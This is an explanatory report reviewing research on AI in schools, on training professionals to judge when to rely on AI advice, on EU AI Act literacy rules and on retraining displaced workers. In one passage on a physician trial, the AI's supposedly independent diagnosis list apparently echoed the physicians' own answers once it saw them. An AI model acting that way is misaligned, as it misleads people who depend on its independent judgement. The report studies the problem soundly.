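Rismanchian and colleagues looked for the same effect outside an experiment, in 3.2 million records from ALEKS, an American maths platform. They compared problems written as text, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, with problems based on graphs, which are harder to paste. After ChatGPT's release, older students spent less time on the text problems when unsupervised. On supervised questions that tested what they had retained, the odds of a correct answer to a text problem fell by about 25%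 relative to graph problems. For a student who used to get 80% right, that would mean a fall to 75%. The researchers inferred chatbot use from these patterns and didn't observe it directly, but it is hard to think of another reason why only the problems that are easy to paste would be affected.

Not all trials support the idea that a chatbot should hold back the answer. Cao and colleagues gave 199 American college students feedback from GPT-5. Those who immediately got the correct answer with an explanation did better on a later test than those who first got encouragement and hints. In Germany, Fütterer and colleagues found that adding prompts about learning strategies to a standard chatbot made no significant difference to how much 241 pupils in grades 7 to 9 learned.

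How students use the answer may matter more. Contractor and Reyes had 211 American undergraduates study an unfamiliar technical topic and write an essay about it, using either generative AI or traditional resources. The AI group knew more about the topic at the end and a week later. Within that group, students who mainly used AI for explanations kept more of the benefit, while those who mainly used it for drafting wrote better essays only while they had access to it. But the students chose how to use it, so those who sought explanations may have been more interested in the topic to begin with.

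The results from ordinary classrooms are mixed:

- In Sierra Leone, teachers used Google's Gemini in half of their maths lessons for eight weeks, in a trial with 1,423 pupils. Scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the comparison group to about its 60th percentile. Pupils who were already good at maths gained more. Google helped to run the trial, and the pupils also worked in pairs and held class discussions, so the AI may not deserve all the credit.
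- In 20 American schools, Oreopoulos and colleagues added an AI tutor to a maths platform for almost 7,000 pupils in grades 6 to 8. It slowed them down, so they completed fewer questions, and it did not improve their overall results on a later test.
- In Taiwan, 770 high school students all had the same AI tutor for a five-month programming course. Those whose exercises came in an order that adapted to their behaviour scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than those who followed a fixed order. This is evidence for adaptive practice, since the trial had no group without the tutor.
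- In England, Kreijkes and colleagues asked 344 pupils aged 14 and 15 to study two texts. Pupils who took notes, with or without a chatbot, understood and remembered more than those who used only the chatbot. Pupils nevertheless preferred the chatbot and thought it helped them more.

The English result is a reason to distrust pupil surveys as evidence that a tool works. Teachers' use of AI needs testing in the same way. In a trial with 193 Turkish teachers, pupils whose teachers got a chatbot for planning and other work ended up less motivated and less confident than the other teachers' pupils. Exam scores didn't change on average, but they fell among the weaker teachers' pupils. The teachers mostly used the chatbot to produce materials and changed little of what it gave them.

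Many reviews of this research are much more enthusiastic than the individual trials. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit of studies that pool the results of earlier research on AI in education. All 39 reached a positive conclusion, and the auditors found serious flaws that peer review had missed. Their unanimity is reason for suspicion because careful individual trials disagree so much.

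### Cognitive offloading and lost skills

Cognitive offloading means handing a mental task to a tool. People did it with shopping lists and calculators long before AI, often sensibly. It harms education when pupils hand over the task the lesson was meant to teach.

Vivancos goes further and claims that habitual offloading to AI destroys the ability to learn and physically damages neural pathways. The trials above don't test that. The Turkish pupils gained less than the others from a few hours of practice, which is different from losing an ability they already had. A pupil who skipped the practice can presumably still go back and do it.

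People who claim that AI damages the brain most often cite an experiment by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues, in which 55 participants wrote essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools. Afterwards, 83% of the ChatGPT group couldn't quote from their own essay, compared with 11% of the others. Electrodes on the scalp also picked up weaker connections between brain regions in the ChatGPT group during the task. That is what one would expect from people who were doing less of the work, and it is not a sign of lasting harm.

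To detect a real loss of skill, researchers would have to test people who already have the skill, let some of them rely on AI for months or years, and then test everyone again without it. The longest delay in the student trials described here was 45 days. Until longer studies exist, schools can reduce the risk with little effort by regularly setting supervised work without AI and keeping the results, so that a decline would at least show up.

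### AI use and scores in PISA 2025

PISA 2025 covered over 760,000 pupils in 91 countries and economies, far more than any trial, but it can't show cause and effect. The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026) reports that pupils who never or almost never used AI to draft written assignments scored 509 in science, compared with 481 for those who used it this way almost daily. Schleicher (2026), in *PISA 2025*, equates 20 points with roughly a year of learning, so the 28-point gap represents nearly a year and a half.

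Family wealth doesn't explain the link between AI use and low scores, because pupils who don't use AI for schoolwork tend to come from poorer homes. But pupils who find writing hard have more reason to ask AI for a draft, so low scores could be a cause of AI use as well as a result. The link also depends on what pupils use AI for. After the OECD accounts for social background, pupils who use AI weekly "to help me learn" score about the same as those who never do, and both groups score higher than daily or occasional users.

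The European Commission's *Friend or foe?* (2026) says PISA confirmed the experimental finding that the effect of AI depends on how students use it. The PISA results do agree with the experiments, which is reassuring, but a survey taken at one point in time can't confirm a causal claim.

Average PISA scores for unaided reading in OECD countries fell by 28 points between 2015 and 2025. The drop was large in tasks such as evaluating information and combining several pieces of evidence, which pupils need to do when they check a chatbot's answers. The share of fast, wrong answers nearly doubled between 2018 and 2025, to 9%. About half of the fall in reading scores happened before the 2022 tests, and so before ChatGPT's release. Schleicher suggests several other causes, including more time on screens, less reading for pleasure and more absence from school. Whatever the cause, extra reading lessons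 may do as much as a course on AI to help pupils question AI.

### What laptops alone achieved in Peru

Giving every pupil an AI account resembles One Laptop per Child, a programme whose founders expected children to teach themselves a great deal if they had their own computers. From 2008, Peru handed out hundreds of thousands of cheap laptops under the programme. The government chose some of the rural primary schools by lottery, so researchers could measure the effect.

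Julian Cristia and colleagues found in *Technology and Child Development* that, after about 15 months, computers per pupil had risen from 0.12 to 1.18. Maths and language scores had not improved, but pupils had made some gains in tests of general reasoning.

*Laptops in the Long Run* (2025), by Santiago Cueto and colleagues, uses ten years of records from 531 schools. The laptops had no significant effect on academic performance or on whether pupils finished primary school, finished secondary school or went to university. Pupils in the laptop schools may have moved up through the grades a little more slowly. They became better at using computers, but early gains in reasoning did not last. Teachers had received some training, but their digital skills were no better and they made little use of the laptops in class.

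The comparison with AI isn't exact. Most of the laptops had no internet connection, and none could answer a child's question, whereas a chatbot can do some teaching by itself. Still, Peru's experience shows that children can learn to use a device without learning anything else from it, and that a short course for teachers may not change their lessons. Estonia is training teachers as well as providing the tools, but it will still need to check what happens in its classrooms. Miami-Dade can count accounts and logins, but such figures don't measure learning, and Peru's access figures also looked excellent.

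### Trials of AI literacy lessons

None of the 52 studies in the Stanford review tests a school course in AI literacy. Evaluations of such courses often ask pupils before and after the course whether they feel they understand AI. Pupils usually say they understand a subject better after a course on it, but the Turkish trial shows how wrong they can be about what they have learned.

At least one small trial measured behaviour. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Brett Puppart and Jaan Aru (2025) randomly assigned final-year high school students to read a text about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it properly, or to a comparison group. Everyone then solved maths puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. Students accepted 52% of the wrong suggestions. Those who had read the text were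 not significantly better at rejecting wrong suggestions, and they ignored more of the correct ones. They seem to have become warier of ChatGPT without getting better at telling its correct suggestions from its wrong ones.

Reading a text once is a weak form of teaching, so this doesn't rule out a benefit from a full course. Sam Wineburg and colleagues found more encouraging results for a related skill in *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (2022). In six 50-minute lessons, American high school students learned and practised a specific routine that professional fact-checkers use, which is to leave an unfamiliar website and search for what others say about it. In a matched comparison of 499 students, those who had the lessons improved more at judging whether online sources were credible. The same routine should help students check a chatbot's factual claims, though it is less use for spotting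 a faulty calculation or a weak argument.

PISA 2025 provides only weak evidence about lessons of this kind. About six in ten pupils said they had been asked in class to assess the quality of AI-generated information. Among them, those who used AI at least weekly to help them learn scored slightly higher in science than those who used it less or not at all. But richer pupils were more likely to have had such lessons, and the OECD found no link on average between assessing AI's output and science scores after accounting for the backgrounds of pupils and schools.

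A school could run a better test itself by giving two similar classes the same set of AI answers, some right and some wrong, teaching one class to check them, and repeating the exercise with new answers a few months later. Teachers should count both the errors pupils accept and the correct answers they reject, because otherwise a class that has learned only to distrust AI would look like a success.

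## Training people to judge when to rely on AI

A nurse or an engineer who accepts an AI's wrong answer can injure someone, so employers have good reason to care how their staff use AI's advice. Most want appropriate reliance, which means accepting an AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. People can fail at this by trusting the AI too much or too little.

Many studies count how often people change their answer to match the AI's. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains why that isn't enough: following the AI is good when its advice helps and bad when it doesn't. A better method looks only at the cases where the person and the AI disagree and one of them is right:

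$$\text{good switches} = \frac{\text{times the person switched to the AI's right answer}}{\text{times the person was wrong and the AI was right}}$$

$$\text{good refusals} = \frac{\text{times the person kept their own right answer}}{\text{times the person was right and the AI was wrong}}$$

Two rates show how well people judge when to rely on AI: how often they switch to the AI's answer when it is right and theirs was wrong, and how often they keep their own answer when it was right and the AI's is wrong. Someone who always accepts the AI's answer scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured both rates in 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 questions, saw an AI system's answer with its sources, and could then change their own. Both rates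 were about 64%. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the AI's help, but they still gave up about a third of their right answers when the AI gave a wrong one.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The review's clearest example is an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The experiment shows that expertise gives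 only partial protection, but hospitals should not expect drops this large, because the researchers invented the AI and chose a high error rate.

Employers use training partly because they usually buy their AI from another company and can't change how it works. But a course that only warns about AI's mistakes can lead people to reject good advice too, as happened with the high school students who read a text about ChatGPT's weaknesses.

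### How much a person can add

Suppose an AI gives the right answer in 85 of 100 cases. An employee checks all 100 answers, corrects 6 of the 15 errors, and wrongly overrules 10 of the right answers. That leaves 85 + 6 − 10 = 81 right answers, so the company would have done better to accept every answer the AI gave.

In general, the gain from having someone check is

$$\text{gain} = (1 - a)\,c - a\,w$$

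where $a$ is the share of cases the AI gets right, $c$ is the share of its errors that the person corrects and $w$ is the share of its right answers that the person wrongly overrules. As $a$ approaches 1, the first term shrinks towards zero and the second term grows. The table applies the formula to the same AI and to one that is right in 98 cases.

| What the employee does | Score if the AI is right on 85 | Score if the AI is right on 98 |
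|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 85 | 98 |
| Corrects 40% of errors, overrules 12% of right answers | 81 | 87 |
| After good training: corrects 40% of errors, overrules 2% of right answers | 89 | 97 |
| Judges every case perfectly | 100 | 100 |

Training that cuts false alarms from 12% to 2% is a great success by most standards. It makes the employee useful alongside the weaker AI, but the stronger AI still does better without the employee's check, and even perfect judgement could improve the stronger AI's results by only two points.

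The calculation changes if a rare error is very costly. If the stronger AI writes 1,000 prescriptions and gets 20 wrong, at an average cost of $10,000 each, accepting every prescription costs $200,000. A trained pharmacist who catches 8 of the errors, and also queries roughly 20 correct prescriptions at $50 each, brings the cost down to $121,000. The $79,000 saved would pay for up to $79 of checking time per prescription. The saving depends on the pharmacist phoning the doctor when in doubt, because replacing a correct prescription with a wrong one could cost as much as one of the AI's own errors.

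*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were in making decisions, while teams tended to gain when they created content. Teams also did well when the people alone were better than the AI, according to an MIT Sloan article about the research.

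This result is now dated, since Vaccaro and colleagues covered studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of which used much weaker AI than today's. The comparison is also demanding, because a team can do worse than the AI alone and still do much better than its human members would have done without it.

Newer trials show the same pattern. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, researchers in Pakistan trained 60 physicians to use AI, then gave half of them access to a chatbot while they diagnosed written cases. Those with the chatbot scored 71.4% and the others 42.6%, but the chatbot alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians using it. If AI keeps improving, more jobs will fall into the right-hand column of the table, and employers will have to consider whether they need a person to check the AI's work, as well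 as how to train that person.

### What training has achieved

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* describes a randomised trial that Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran in 2023 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The "jagged frontier" is their term for the uneven boundary between what AI does well and what it does badly, which people can't easily guess from how hard a task looks. About half of the consultants worked on ideas for a new shoe, a task the researchers had confirmed GPT-4 could do well. The rest analysed a company's brands using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the notes contained details that changed the answer, which GPT-4 tended to get wrong.

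In both halves, some consultants had no AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 plus training videos and documents on how to use it.

| Group | Quality of work on the shoe task, out of 10 | Correct answers on the brand task |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.4 | 84.5% |
| GPT-4 | 5.7 | 70.6% |
| GPT-4 and training | 5.9 | 60% |

Training slightly improved performance on the work that AI was good at and seems to have worsened it on the other task. The second effect is uncertain, because a gap that large between the two AI groups would appear by chance about 8% of the time even if training made no difference. The trained group also finished the brand task faster than the untrained AI users. One possible explanation is that learning to write better prompts made the consultants more confident in the AI without teaching them to spot its mistakes. Graders who didn't know the right answer found the AI users'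 recommendations more coherent, even when they were wrong, so a manager reading them might not have noticed the errors.

The trial included only one task of this kind, which the researchers designed so that GPT-4 would fail. Current models would probably solve it. The lesson about the training might still hold. The training covered how to get more out of AI but gave people little practice in catching its errors.

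Training people to judge their own ability more accurately has not solved the problem of misplaced reliance on AI either. In a 2023 experiment with 249 people, described in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), He, Kuiper and Gadiraju found that people who overrate their own ability tend to reject AI advice they should accept. A tutorial could correct this overestimate. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) revisited that work on logical reasoning and confirmed that, among people who had misjudged their own performance, the average error in their estimates fell from 1.67 to 1.14. But the tutorial did not clearly help when the AI gave misleading advice, and it lowered the share of correct final answers by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a plausible range from a 9-point drop to a 6-point rise.

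*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what AI can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the gap on the other three averaged about 28 points. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

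Twenty hours of training therefore did not fully protect these physicians from wrong AI recommendations. The trial can't show whether the course helped, because all of them had taken it. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or more. The physicians also had no particular reason to expect that half of the recommendations would be wrong, and a hospital would soon stop using an AI with that error rate.

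*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnoses in an early randomised trial, and suggests that the benefits may be larger when physicians have had AI training. The large gain in the first Pakistani trial is consistent with this. But the physicians in that trial scored 42.6% without AI, while those in the earlier American trial had a median of 74%, so the Pakistani physicians had much more room to improve. Measuring the effect of training would require a trial that randomly assigns physicians to be trained or not and gives both groups the same AI.

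Years of experience in a job seem to help more reliably than a short course, though not always. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), experienced tutors and members of the public judged teaching decisions with help from an AI. When the AI's label was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the public 75.5%. When the AI also gave written reasons, the two groups no longer differed significantly. However, a school experiment, *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), found that a workshop improved pupils' judgement of AI answers.

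### Changing the tool or the order of work

If people accept wrong advice because it appears before they have thought about the problem, the obvious remedy is to make them answer first. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which interventions that forced people to think before accepting AI advice reduced overreliance. Participants liked these interventions less, which matters to employers because staff find ways around procedures that annoy them.

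A more recent trial found no such advantage. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 American physicians a version of GPT-4 that compared its own diagnosis with theirs, listed where they disagreed and criticised both. Some physicians saw the AI's analysis first, and others had to commit to an answer before seeing it. Those who answered first scored 75% using ordinary reference sources and 82% after seeing the AI's analysis. Those who saw the analysis first scored 85%, and the difference between 82% and 85% could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, those who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher.

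The AI's behaviour may explain part of this. When physicians gave their answer first, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of their diagnoses in 48% of the cases the researchers checked, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The AI had been given the physician's answer and may have repeated those diagnoses. A hospital that wants two independent opinions should therefore hide the physician's answer from the AI as well as the AI's from the physician.

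The advice in that trial was also mostly good. Answering before seeing the AI's answer should help most when the AI is often wrong, and by the formula above, people who defer to an accurate AI lose little. An employer could use this slower procedure only for cases where the AI has a poor record.

Another approach is to warn people about individual answers. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up to the Pakistani trial of flawed advice. All 72 physicians had AI training, and ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation's accuracy, as judged by three other AI models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, though the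 true benefit could be from about 1 to 14 points.

This is better evidence than exists for any of the courses, because the comparison group had the same training and lacked only the warnings. But real errors may be harder to flag than these, which the researchers planted and the other models therefore had a good chance of detecting. If several models learned the same mistake from similar data, the light would stay green, and a physician who had learned to trust it might check less than before.

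Showing sources carries a similar risk. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while source citations and visible contradictions made them rely less on wrong ones. Chanda and colleagues asked their physicians whether each source supported the AI's answer. When the AI was wrong and physicians saw no support in its sources, they kept their own right answer 92% of the time. When they thought a source supported the wrong answer, they kept their own only 34.8% of the time. There were fewer than 50 such cases, and physicians who already doubted themselves may have been readier to see support. Still, the sources helped physicians who could tell that they didn't support the answer and misled the others, so practice in checking whether a source supports a claim may be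 more useful than general warnings about AI.

The best design also depends on the work. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared ways of presenting advice, such as adding an explanation or the AI's estimated probability for each answer. The one that best helped people recover from AI errors differed between visual puzzles and verbal logic questions. The logic questions had only 20 people in each group, too few for an employer to rely on the study's ranking, but the result is a good reason to try more than one design. Making answers quicker to check is probably a safe choice for most work, because research cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* found that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify.

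Employers can also collect independent answers from several people and AI models and combine them by a fixed rule, so that no one has to judge the AI. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 written cases, in which mixed groups of people and AI did better than either alone because they made different mistakes. This method requires several opinions per case, which few clinics can afford for routine work, and staff who can still reach a diagnosis without AI.

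### Whether AI literacy brings better judgement or more confidence

Like schools, employers often evaluate a course by asking participants whether they now understand AI. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people did an interactive exercise in which they played an AI model in training, and 133 did a different activity. The first group rated their own AI literacy about 0.6 standard deviations higher. Trust in AI fell by a similar amount in both groups, probably because both activities discussed AI's limits. The higher ratings could reflect real knowledge, but they don't show that participants would catch more errors.

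People's ratings of their own AI skills often don't match their test results. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a mismatch between self-reported AI literacy and what objective tests measure. In *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), people judged videos that might be AI-generated. Those who rated their own AI literacy higher judged the videos better, but they also overestimated their performance by more. Overconfidence rose by 0.26 to 0.48 standard deviations for each standard deviation of self-rated literacy, depending on how the researchers measured it. This is a correlation, and people who think highly of themselves may simply rate themselves highly on everything.

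Confidence matters at work because people who feel sure won't ask for a second opinion. People are well calibrated if their confidence matches their accuracy, for example if they are right in about 80% of the cases where they feel 80% sure. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) trained people to recognise blast cells (immature blood cells that can be a sign of leukaemia) and let them practise with an AI's predictions. Only the group that saw the less well-calibrated version of the AI's probabilities became better calibrated, and that group gained little or no advantage in telling the cells apart. So people can learn how far to trust their own judgement even when it doesn't improve, which still has some value if they pass doubtful cases to a specialist.

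An employer who tests staff with real cases also needs to be sure of the right answers. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* studied people labeling medical images with AI help. They seemed to rely too heavily on the AI in 15.6% of decisions when judged against the original labels. Removing ambiguous images lowered the figure to 11.4%, and replacing the original labels with an independent radiologist's lowered it to 7.8%. So about half of the apparent overreliance depended on test cases that were unclear or wrongly labeled.

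### Loss of skill among professionals

Someone who stops practising may lose the skill needed to check the AI or to work without it. In a 2025 study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked for this loss by comparing doctors' unaided colonoscopies before and after AI was introduced.

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. Four centres in Poland introduced such a system in late 2021, and doctors then did some examinations with it and some without. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI before and after the system arrived. In the three months before, the 19 doctors, all very experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 examinations, a fall of 6 percentage points, with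 a plausible range from 1.6 to 10.5.

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so another change during the same period could explain the result. Workload is one possibility, because the centres carried out 1,382 examinations in the later period, including those with AI, and tired or hurried doctors find fewer adenomas. The patients may also have differed in ways nobody recorded. Three months is a short time for an expert to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations, and the doctors may instead have paid less attention when the AI was off. That would also harm patients, but a reminder might fix it, whereas a lost skill would take practice to rebuild.

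People can gain skill when an AI comments on their work instead of doing it for them. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) studied a system used in clinics in Kenya, which raised an alert only after a clinician had recorded something that looked like a mistake. Over time, clinicians with the system made fewer of the common mistakes even before any alert appeared, so they seem to have learned from it. However, they may partly have learned what to write down to avoid an alert. OpenAI, whose model the system used, also helped to run the study. By contrast, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that talking with an AI corrected people's false beliefs but built no lasting skill at spotting misinformation.

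If the AI is reliable and always available, a hospital may reasonably let some skills fade, as most people have done with long division. But it needs to keep the skills that staff use to catch serious errors or to keep working when the AI fails. A clinic could have doctors do some examinations without AI every month and track their detection rate. This would cost little and reveal a decline like the Polish one early.

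### What the law requires of employers

The European Union's AI Act is the main law that addresses training of this kind. Since February 2025, Article 4 has applied to organisations of any size that supply AI systems or use them in their work. The original text, reproduced by the German consultancy DATUREX, required them to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff.

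The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) softened this duty. Organisations must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but they don't have to guarantee any particular level in any individual. Lawmakers said that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and placed an extra burden on smaller firms. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

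The duty covers contractors and anyone else who operates AI on the organisation's behalf, and the measures have to suit what those people already know, how they use the AI and whom it affects. A hospital and a bakery that both use a chatbot would therefore need different training. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *AI literacy* that organisations don't need a certificate, a standard course or a special AI officer. It recommends keeping records of the training, because a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, particularly if someone is harmed.

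Stricter rules will apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether someone can repay a loan. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 requires suppliers to design the systems so that overseers can stay aware of automation bias. The 2026 amendments postponed these rules for most stand-alone systems from August 2026 to December 2027.

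A company could probably satisfy Article 4 with a short course adapted to each role and a record of who attended, but the experiments give little reason to think that this alone would make staff better at catching errors. Even a well-trained loan officer can't properly check forty applications an hour. Lawmakers therefore gave up less protection by softening Article 4 than by delaying the high-risk rules, which also cover the system's design and the authority of the person overseeing it.

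## Retraining workers whose jobs change or disappear

Training in how to check an AI's answers doesn't help an office clerk whose employer no longer needs clerks. Displaced workers, who lose their jobs because the work has moved, shrunk or gone to a machine, often have to find a different kind of work. Governments were paying for retraining long before modern AI, with disappointing results. Molly Kinder of the Brookings Institution, quoted in a Miami Herald column, calls retraining policy "one of the worst-performing categories of labor market intervention". But in randomised trials, some programmes focused on particular industries have raised earnings by a tenth to a third for five years or more.

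Anyone planning a retraining programme has to decide whom to train, for which jobs and with which employers, and what the trainees will live on in the meantime.

### Whom to train

AI exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, is a poor guide to who needs help. A marketing manager and a secretary may be equally exposed, but the manager probably has more savings and more places to apply. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, therefore rate occupations on adaptive capacity, which is how well their workers could get through a job loss and into new work. Their index covers 356 occupations and 95.9% of the American workforce, and gives equal weight to four things:

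- **Savings.** This is the typical worker's wealth, leaving out homes, businesses and vehicles and subtracting unsecured debts. People with savings can wait for a suitable job.
- **Transferable skills.** Occupations score higher if their skills resemble those of many other jobs, especially in growing occupations.
- **Local jobs.** Workers in densely populated job markets have more employers to try.
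- **Age.** A high share of workers aged 55 or over lowers the score. In one American study they cite, displaced workers aged 55 to 64 were 16 percentage points less likely to find another job than those aged 35 to 44.

For each component, Manning and Aguirre calculate how many standard deviations an occupation lies above or below the average, written $z$ below. They then average the four and rank the result:

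$$\text{adaptive capacity} = \text{percentile rank of } \frac{z_{\text{savings}} + z_{\text{skills}} + z_{\text{local jobs}} - z_{\text{age}}}{4}$$

A score of 14 means that the occupation's average worker is better placed than 14% of American workers.

| Occupation | Workers | AI exposure | Adaptive capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| General office clerks | 2.5 million | 50% | 22 |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants (except legal, medical and executive) | 1.7 million | 59% | 14 |
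| Medical secretaries | 831,000 | 62% | 23 |
| Information security analysts | 179,000 | 54% | 97 |
| Marketing managers | 385,000 | 60% | 100 |

Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter of the workforce, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average adaptive capacity. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2% of the workforce studied, are in occupations that rank in the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity. The first two rows of the table account for 4.2 million of them, so a programme for the most vulnerable would mostly serve office staff. The 6.1 million live all over the country, with somewhat higher shares in college towns and state capitals. The total depends on the data, since an apparently earlier version of the abstract gives a total of only 3.3 million across 300 occupations.

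The index doesn't predict who will lose a job, and its occupational averages don't show differences between individuals, such as a secretary with large savings or a manager with none. It also counts youth as an advantage but covers only people who already have an occupation, so it misses young people who were never hired. Manning and Aguirre acknowledge that the skills measure could overstate workers' adaptability if AI makes the same skill redundant in many occupations at once, because their skills might then no longer transfer anywhere.

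The people who need the most help do not necessarily gain the most from retraining. In *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, Jacobs and Canedy (2026) analysed records from the main US federal programme and scored each participant on changes in pay and in how routine their work was. About 75% of participants aged 15 to 19 improved their score, compared with 47% of those aged 60 to 64. Teenagers start on low pay, so they would have improved more even without retraining. Still, a 62-year-old clerk may be better off with income support than with a year of retraining.

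### What to train them for

The federal programme operates under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA) of 2014. Local job centres help people look for work and give some of them vouchers for training. According to Jacobs and Canedy, about 200,000 people a year receive vouchers, at a total cost of about $500 million. Only about 5% of the participants in their records received any training.

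The most direct evidence on AI and retraining comes from the same programme. For *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York report, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) collected records of more than 1.6 million training periods between 2012 and 2023. For 108,215 of these, they knew the trainee's occupation and earnings before and after training and could find a suitable comparison worker.

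Each comparison worker had received help with job search but no training. Both members of a pair had left the programme in the same year and had come from the same broad group of occupations, with similar AI exposure. The researchers also matched them as closely as possible on age, sex, education, location and other characteristics. They then compared the two workers' earnings in the three quarters after each left the programme.

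| Trainees | Extra earnings per quarter, in 2010 dollars |
|---|---|
| Came from a more AI-exposed occupation | $1,466 |
| Came from a less AI-exposed occupation | $1,945 |
| Aimed for a more AI-exposed occupation | $1,039 |
| Aimed for a less AI-exposed occupation | $2,272 |

Workers from exposed occupations gained an average of $1,466 a quarter, or roughly 14% of what they had earned before. Hyman and colleagues report a 29% penalty for aiming at AI-intensive work, which compares the $1,039 in the table with that average. But the average covers everyone from an exposed occupation, whatever job they trained for. Those who aimed for AI-intensive work gained 54% less than trainees who aimed for less exposed jobs. Trainees chose their own goals, and those aiming for exposed jobs started on higher pay, so the choice of goal may not explain the whole gap.

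The label "AI-intensive" is also misleading. It describes occupations in which machines could do many of the tasks, according to a 2018 measure, whether or not the workers use AI. Cashiers and customer service representatives ranked among the highest on this measure. The penalty is a reason to avoid training people for clerical jobs that software may soon do, but it is weak evidence about courses on building or supervising AI systems.

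Some people moved into more exposed work and earned more. Hyman and colleagues call an occupation "AI retrainable" if its trainees did both on average, and estimate that 25–40% of occupations qualify. Former paralegals often moved into more exposed office work, such as jobs as insurance claims clerks. Nursing assistants earned more without much change in exposure, which is consistent with qualifying as registered nurses. Customer service representatives tended to move into physical jobs such as truck driving.

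Truck driving was also the most common occupation after training in Jacobs and Canedy's data, with 16% of trainees. Driverless trucks may threaten this job even if chatbots don't, so a sponsor should consider robots and vehicles as well as language models before calling a job safe.

Hyman and colleagues have since revised their paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, using data up to 2024. They now report that gains for workers from exposed occupations rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024 (another version of the abstract gives $900 and $2,900). They attribute the rise mainly to people moving into less exposed work and, to a lesser extent, to more courses teaching skills that complement AI. The 29% penalty appears in neither abstract. The advice to look for less exposed work is much the same, but the $1,470 figure now looks like an average of two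 very different periods.

The labour market may explain much of the difference. The gains in the original report also came mostly from recent years, when employers were short of workers. Hyman and colleagues suggest that a certificate is worth more when firms have to consider applicants they would normally reject. If so, the same course could help trainees much less in a year when AI is reducing hiring.

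There are other reasons for caution:

- The main estimates cover only people with earnings in every quarter studied, before and after the programme. Adding people with no earnings barely changed the results, so this limitation is less serious than it sounds.
- Three quarters is too short to show whether a gain lasts.
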